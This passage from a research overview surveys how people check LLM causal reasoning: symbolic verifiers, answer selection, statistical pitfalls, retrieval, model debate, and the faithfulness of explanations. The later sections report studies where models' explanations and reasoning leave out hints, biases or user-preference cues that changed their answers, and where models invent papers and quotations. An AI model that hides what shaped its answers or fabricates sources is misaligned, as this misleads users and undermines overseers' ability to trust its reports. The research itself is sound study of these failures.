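*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check with a program called DoVerifier. A language model answers a question with a causal graph and a formula, which the program translates into a standard form. DoVerifier then applies every rule that the graph allows and repeats this on each result, for up to 20 steps. It counts the model's formula as correct if some sequence of rules connects it to the reference formula.

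The researchers tried it on CLadder, the set of calculated causal problems, with four small models. They compared it with an exact text match and with GPT-4o as a judge. The figures are the share of formulas that each method accepted:

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
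| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

Scoring by exact match underrates some models, since Mistral 7B often wrote a correct formula in a different form. GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It marked only 66% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's formulas as correct, although 88% matched the reference exactly, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the exact matches.

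DoVerifier also achieved perfect precision and recall on more than 10,000 artificial pairs of formulas. This shows that it finds derivations when they exist. The test did not measure how often it accepts wrong formulas, because the rules could connect the two formulas in every pair.

For the last column, the program checked the model's formula for problems without using the reference, and the model tried again after receiving feedback. One message warns against holding fixed a variable that lies between cause and effect. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come just from asking twice. The feedback also doesn't depend on the original question, so a model could end up with a valid formula that answers a different question. The feedback was less effective when the model had the graph wrong.

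The most serious gap in this kind of check is that it doesn't catch a wrong graph. If a model's graph leaves out severity, P(R | do(T)) = P(R | T) is a valid step, so the argument that the treatment does harm passes the check.

### Checking without a reference answer

DoVerifier grades an answer against a reference formula, which users don't have. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) uses CALVER, a program that works without one. It checks six parts of an argument: the graph, the question, the choice of variables to adjust for, the format of the derivation, the calculated result and the final answer. The argument about the treatment would fail the check on the choice of variables because it doesn't adjust for any.

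The researchers used CALVER to choose the best of several attempts by the same model. Voting, which picks the most common answer, works badly when a question has several correct answers. Suppose 60% of attempts are correct but divide evenly among four answers, while the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. Each correct answer gets 15% of the votes, so the wrong one wins with 40%.

On problems where the graph was given, CALVER chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for voting, about 30% for the model's own confidence and about 27% for another language model as judge. A judge with 72 billion parameters did no better than voting, even though it had the same graph. However, CALVER had an advantage on these problems because it used the same test of validity as the grading.

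CALVER's results on written descriptions are more convincing, because the models had to work out the graph themselves and the grading used the true graph. On stories with distracting details, the models recovered the whole graph only 34% of the time, yet CALVER chose a right answer 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for voting. A mistake in one part of a graph often doesn't affect the answer, although a single missing arrow can reverse it, as in the treatment example.

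Vaidya and colleagues also found that 51 (8.7%) of the 585 arguments about the size of an effect that passed all six checks reached the wrong conclusion. In 45 of these, the effect was so close to the threshold in the question that a permitted rounding error could change the answer. The other six adjusted for the treatment itself. Two stricter conditions removed all 51, but they guarantee a correct conclusion only if the graph and the data are correct. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, all from 2024.

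When a text states its causal links plainly, extracting one graph and letting a program solve the problem works better than checking each attempt. On such texts, the first method was right 92.8% of the time and the second 83.7%. On stories, the two did about equally well.

Most causal arguments are in ordinary prose and contain no formula to verify. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the open what-if questions in WhatIfBench, had GPT-5.4 turn each answer into a graph of causal links and then judge whether the answer stated each link. On average, 65.9% of the links from GPT-5.5's answers passed, as did 63.4% of those from Claude Opus 4.7's. But GPT-5.4 had extracted the links itself, so some of the failures may be its own misreadings. The check also tests only whether an answer states a link, so "Doctors gave the treatment, which made patients worse" would pass even if the treatment did no harm.

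### Statistical pitfalls, with and without code

The treatment example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole group reverses within each subgroup. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on this and 14 other challenges, each with five datasets of more than 500 rows. The models either answered directly from the raw data or wrote code to analyse it and interpreted the output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a hidden list of criteria. The scores below are percentages of the available points. The confounding scores cover Simpson's paradox and selection bias, in which a pattern arises from how people came to be included in the data.

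| Model | All pitfalls, direct | All pitfalls, with code | Confounding, direct | Confounding, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

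Code helped the stronger models most with confounding. The two small models in the table did worse with code, partly because their programs often failed to run. With code, o4-mini also lost about ten points on working out causal structure and eight on indirect effects, although the paper's overview describes substantial gains on every task. Code makes the arithmetic reliable but doesn't show which comparison to make. For example, a program that compared all treated patients with all untreated ones would correctly return −14 points, even if that was the wrong comparison.

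The effect of hints supports this. GPT-4.1's score with code fell from 57.8 on the easiest version of the questions, which named the variable to adjust for, to 19.7 on the hardest, which gave no guidance. Some of the drop may come from the grading, though. For Simpson's paradox, an answer had to explain that the overall pattern was misleading to get full marks, but the hardest question didn't ask for that.

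Three statisticians also graded 150 of the answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points. That is a large difference for a single answer, since most models averaged below 40%, but it affects averages less if GPT-4o scored some answers too high and others too low.

In another test, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial under either name in all four cases, so it was also right only half the time. Users can easily try a similar check by changing a name that should not affect the answer.

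Familiarity with a pitfall can also lead a model to identify it where it doesn't exist. When the researchers asked whether Dutch data on research grants showed bias against women, every model they tested answered incorrectly. Some treated the raw difference in success rates as bias and others invoked Simpson's paradox, but a careful analysis supported neither interpretation.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at analysing data, as GPT-6 Astra's scores above 90% on *CausalDS* showed. Models still struggle with misleading correlations when they have to plan their own experiments. ACED-Repair, the fault-finding test by Chen and colleagues, includes systems where the correlation points in the opposite direction to the right fix, much as it does for the treatment. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of these systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 39% and Claude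 Opus 5.5 in 38%. A fix also had to use roughly the right dose, so some failures were unrelated to direction.

### Looking for sources

Checking a derivation can't show whether the arrows in the graph represent real causal relationships. One way to check the arrows is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages.

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, did this with more than 2,500 papers on cerebral palsy. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which variables directly cause which in two graphs that experts had drawn, one about the energy patients use in walking and one about how they walk. They left the two papers containing those graphs out of the collection. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

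| Method | Energy: real links found (of 30) | Energy: false links | Walking: real links found (of 16) | Walking: false links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Basic text search | 16 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| RAPTOR (adds summaries) | 29 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| LightRAG (adds a network of concepts) | 28 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| HippoRAG 2 (adds a network of concepts) | 25 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

RAPTOR had the best overall score on the first graph, a result Batool and colleagues emphasise. It improved the score mostly by finding 12 more real links, while the number of false ones fell only from 15 to 11. The basic search was better at removing false links, eliminating nine while losing one real one. On the second graph, no method did better overall than the model's own knowledge. Giving the model more passages didn't reliably help either.

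Papers often report only that two things are associated, or that one affects the other indirectly, and neither finding supports an arrow for a direct cause. For example, a paper on the hospital above might correctly report that treated patients recovered less often. A model that cited this paper as evidence that the treatment causes harm would be making the same faulty argument, even though the source is real.

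A model asked to supply its own sources may invent them. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether research supported 17 causal claims about illness, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". For each claim they accepted, the models had to cite three papers, each with a link and an exact quotation. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and the other six unsupported.

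Most of the models accepted all 11 supported claims, but each rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. The prompt's instruction to imagine being a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" may have encouraged this. Of the 369 papers the models cited, only 103 existed, 67 supported the claim, and nine came with a genuine quotation that supported it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at citing real papers (28 of 48), but only one of its quotations was genuine.

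Most of the models seem to have answered from memory, so a current chatbot with web search would probably invent far fewer papers. The test still shows why a user should open each source and find the quoted passage. Even when the verdict is correct, the cited paper may not exist or may not support it.

Retrieval can also make a model consistently wrong. In *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024) asked six models ten related questions about each of 18 links, and counted a "hallucination" when the answers contradicted one another. Retrieval cut the rate from 50% to 13.9%. But the models retrieved text from a mock answer key that the researchers had written, with sentences such as "primary care physicians rate strongly affects life expectancy". The models mostly followed what they read, so they might have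 been just as consistent if the key had been wrong.

### Debate between models

In a debate, one model criticises another's argument, and either can change its answer. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) tested debate on all 10,112 CLadder questions with two open models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One model answered with a short explanation, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more replies.

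In one question, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The models had to decide whether talent affects how hard the students work. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because of the correlation. Qwen3 replied that admission is a collider. Among admitted students, those with less talent tend to have worked harder, or they wouldn't have got in, so the correlation appears even if talent has no effect on effort. DeepSeek-R1 then correctly changed its answer to no.

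| | Before debate | After debate | What-if questions, before | What-if questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 84.2% | 89.4% | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 80.0% |

Debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. The corrected answers included 577 that a model had given with more than 90% confidence. But Vamosi and Forkert don't compare debate with having one model recheck its own answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

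The two models failed to agree on only 148 questions. More than 10% of the final answers were wrong, so the models agreed on a wrong answer for over 900 questions. The exchange ended as soon as the second model accepted the first one's answer, so the models never debated a mistake that both accepted from the start.

The better argument doesn't always win a debate between models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were both more likely to give in to a more confident opponent, and Qwen3's longer, more direct replies looked persuasive even when they were wrong. More than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's replies were 100 characters or shorter, so it sometimes had the right answer but gave no reasons for it.

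The two debaters were also related, because this version of DeepSeek-R1 is built on Qwen2.5, an earlier model in the same family as Qwen3. Methods that combine several models often assume that such overlap doesn't matter. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026), for example, assumes that each of its language-model "experts" is wrong less than half the time and that their errors are approximately independent. Under those assumptions, if five experts were each wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Shared training texts make the errors less independent, whether the models debate or simply vote.

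## Does a model's explanation show how it reached its answer?

A model's explanation is faithful only if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Suppose a model reads a report about a power cut, rates "the storm caused the blackout" at 85 out of 100, and explains that the wind brought down power lines. Even if that is true and the argument is formally valid, the model may have chosen 85 for another reason, such as storms and blackouts often being mentioned together in its training text.

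Models learn from text full of explanations, so they can write a plausible one for almost any answer. Gao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was better at explaining causes than at judging them. When a user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the model writes them in a separate computation that starts from that answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever led to the answer.

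Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into three models' reasoning, such as one giving a reason to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The models usually followed the inserted reason, but when asked about the omission, they acknowledged that reason in 1% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and on how sensible the reason was.

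### The edit test

To test the explanation of the blackout, we can change the story so that the power lines run underground, then ask for a new rating. If it stays at 85, the fallen lines probably did little to produce the first rating, unless the story contains another sufficient reason. Perhaps the storm also flooded the town's substation. Here are the ratings that two imaginary models might give to four versions of the story:

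| Power lines | Substation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead, blown down | Flooded | 85 | 85 |
| Underground | Flooded | 85 | 85 |
| Overhead, blown down | Dry | 85 | 85 |
| Underground | Dry | 20 | 85 |

Changing only the lines doesn't affect either model's rating. Model A's rating falls when both reasons are removed, so its explanation was incomplete but not false. Model B gives 85 whatever happened to the lines and the substation, so neither can explain its rating. The tester should also repeat each question to allow for sampling noise.

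An explanation can also leave out something that affected the answer, like the boss's opinion in the earlier ice cream sales example. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) addresses both faults by defining a faithful explanation as one that often cites the concepts that strongly affect the answer and rarely cites those that don't.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, measure this with a correlation. They add a word or phrase to a question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the addition. Suppose 100 such edits give these results:

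| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Edit didn't change the answer | 15 | 45 |

The correlation is

(30 × 45 − 10 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.49.

A model that mentioned every edit would never omit an influential one, but it would get no credit, because its mentions would not show which edits influenced its answer.

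Some of the questions were about motives, which are close to causal questions. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether the motive is helpfulness or a wish to take credit. Adding "secretly" might change the answer, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, started with correlations near zero. Rewarding them for mentioning only the edits that mattered raised the correlation to as much as 0.664. When they were trained only to predict which edits would change their answers, they learned to do so but still didn't mention those edits in their explanations.

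A user can also ask the model for the smallest change to the story that would bring the rating below 40, then try that change in a new conversation to see whether the rating falls below 40. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this on other kinds of question and found that each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

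Even well-designed edit tests have limits. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests compare only outputs, so they measure whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. A model could pass every test and still produce its answers and explanations by unrelated processes. Failing is more informative than passing, but it isn't conclusive, because an added phrase can change the answer indirectly by drawing attention to another part of the text.

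### Hints that explanations leave out

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) looked for unfaithful explanations by searching for words that, when added to a question, would change a small model's answer without appearing in its explanation. It found such words for 37% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset.

The same year, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that biased them toward an answer, for example by suggesting one or by including worked examples in which the answer was always A. The bias changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. One of the 13 tasks was causal judgement, which has 187 yes-or-no questions about how a typical person would assign causes. In a sample question from *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), a machine short-circuits only if a black wire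 and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, and one day both do.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on 100 of these causal questions. An explanation failed if added words or a hint changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention them. These are the results for four of their 11 models:

| Model | Correct answers | Passed with added words | Passed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
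| Llama 2 13B Chat | 56% | 80% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 76% | 35% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 56% | 95% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 44% | 89% | 100% |

GPT-2, the oldest and weakest of these models, has a perfect score for hints because they rarely changed its answers. Interpreting a pass rate therefore requires knowing how often the hint changed the answer. The columns also test different things, since models wrote their explanations after answering in the added-words test but reasoned before answering in the hints test. All the models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their answers may have had no good reason for an explanation to report.

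### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Newer hint experiments cover much stronger models, but the main experiments don't use causal questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 39.7% of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a similar test from 2025, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend partly on the scoring method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

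People who read only a model's final answer learn less about how the model reached it. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so ordinary summarising could explain much of the gap.

Explanations written after the answer can be far worse at showing what influenced it. Eftekharizadeh told four small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three of them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Three of the four credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%. The request for an explanation ended with the word "Because", which may have encouraged the models to argue for the option instead of describing what had influenced them. The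 study used only questions with at least two wrong options, which excluded yes-or-no causal questions.

Where a model finds a hint also affects whether its reasoning discloses the hint's influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the user had a known preference, such as a political leaning. When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow it if they had found it through a tool, such as by opening the user's emails, than if it was in the user's message. Some answers may have matched by chance, since each preference had only two sides, and a model that ignored the preference had nothing to disclose. Still, if a model searches a company's emails for the cause of a lost contract, its reasoning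 can't be relied on to reveal that the manager's messages already blamed the supplier.

These experiments look for failures, so they can make explanations seem less useful than they are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, which is evidence that a model's explanations contain some self-knowledge.

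But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The other tasks included predicting heart disease and income from short profiles, so the study doesn't show how well models explain ratings of causal strength.

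An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness across the models and datasets it tested. For example, a model can accurately report that it rated the storm at 85 because of the fallen lines, even though a fire at the power station caused the outage.

### Choosing between competing explanations

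Another line of work asks which of several explanations is best. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, used two sets of causal questions, COPA and E-CARE, in which a model must choose the more plausible of two causes or effects. They had GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models write an explanation for each option as a series of if-then steps, then scored the explanations on four qualities:

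- Consistency: whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the steps.
- Parsimony: how few steps the derivation needs, and how few new concepts the explanation introduces.
- Coherence: how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, according to a separate language model.
- Uncertainty: how much the explanation hedges with words such as "probably".

Suppose a model is asked whether a storm or the early closure of shops caused a blackout. It could argue that early closing cuts demand, that a sudden cut in demand unbalances the grid, and that an unbalanced grid shuts down. This argument is consistent, but it needs more steps and assumptions than the storm explanation.

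A simple statistical model combined the scores and chose the option with the better explanation. The table shows how often each method picked the right answer from GPT-3.5's explanations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 54% |
| Number of steps | 67% | 66% |
| New concepts | 67% | 66% |
| Coherence | 66% | 56% |
| Uncertainty | 70% | 59% |
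| All of these combined | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59% | 43% |
| Human judges | 95% | 90% |

Consistency was almost useless because the models wrote logically consistent explanations for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. The combined score did nearly as well on the Llama 2 models' explanations, at 70% to 74%. But it doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a false explanation with few steps and no hedging can score higher than a true one.

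This method measures the quality of an explanation, not its faithfulness. The models wrote an argument for each option on request, including the one they would have rejected, and an argument for a rejected option can't be the reason for their choice. The scores would also be the same if a model chose its answers at random and wrote the explanations afterwards.

### Evidence from inside the model

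Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for a causal judgment there, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, like the one Kong and Li used to recover correct answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used a probe on 80 CLadder questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight open models, the probe recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that a model can contain the right causal answer without expressing it.

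One reason to doubt this is that the probe did almost as well on a model with half a billion parameters as on one with 72 billion, and so small a model seems unlikely to have solved nearly every problem. The probe may have picked up patterns in the questions, much as Clarke and colleagues' random forest did. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the answers were partly tied to the format of the questions, and they rely more on a better-controlled set. But Qwen2.5-14B's stated answers to that set were all correct too, so it contains no case where the model had the right answer internally but gave a wrong one.

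Changing how the question was asked also made a large difference, and users can do this more easily than they can work with the model's internals. On the questions that defied common sense, Qwen2.5-7B got 26% right when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that probing gives an upper limit on the information a model could use, and that researchers have to alter the model's internal activity to find out what it does use. Ding and Zhang tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the strength of the signal they had found didn't reliably change the answers. Replacing the whole internal state with one from another question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but they replaced it near the end of the network, where the state may contain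 little more than the other question's answer.

Such experiments also need strict controls. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found an internal signal that closely tracked which option the expert had named, and altering it changed what the model was about to write in its explanation. This does not prove that the explanation drew on the expert's opinion, because a signal derived in the same way from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed this kind of check on one measure, but the result is uncertain because the real and scrambled edits differed in size.

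To meet this standard in the blackout example, a researcher would have to change only the model's internal representation of the power lines and show that the rating falls more than it does after an equally large edit based on scrambled labels. Nobody seems to have published such a test for ratings of causal strength. The test would also require access to the network itself, so users of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can test explanations only by editing the story.
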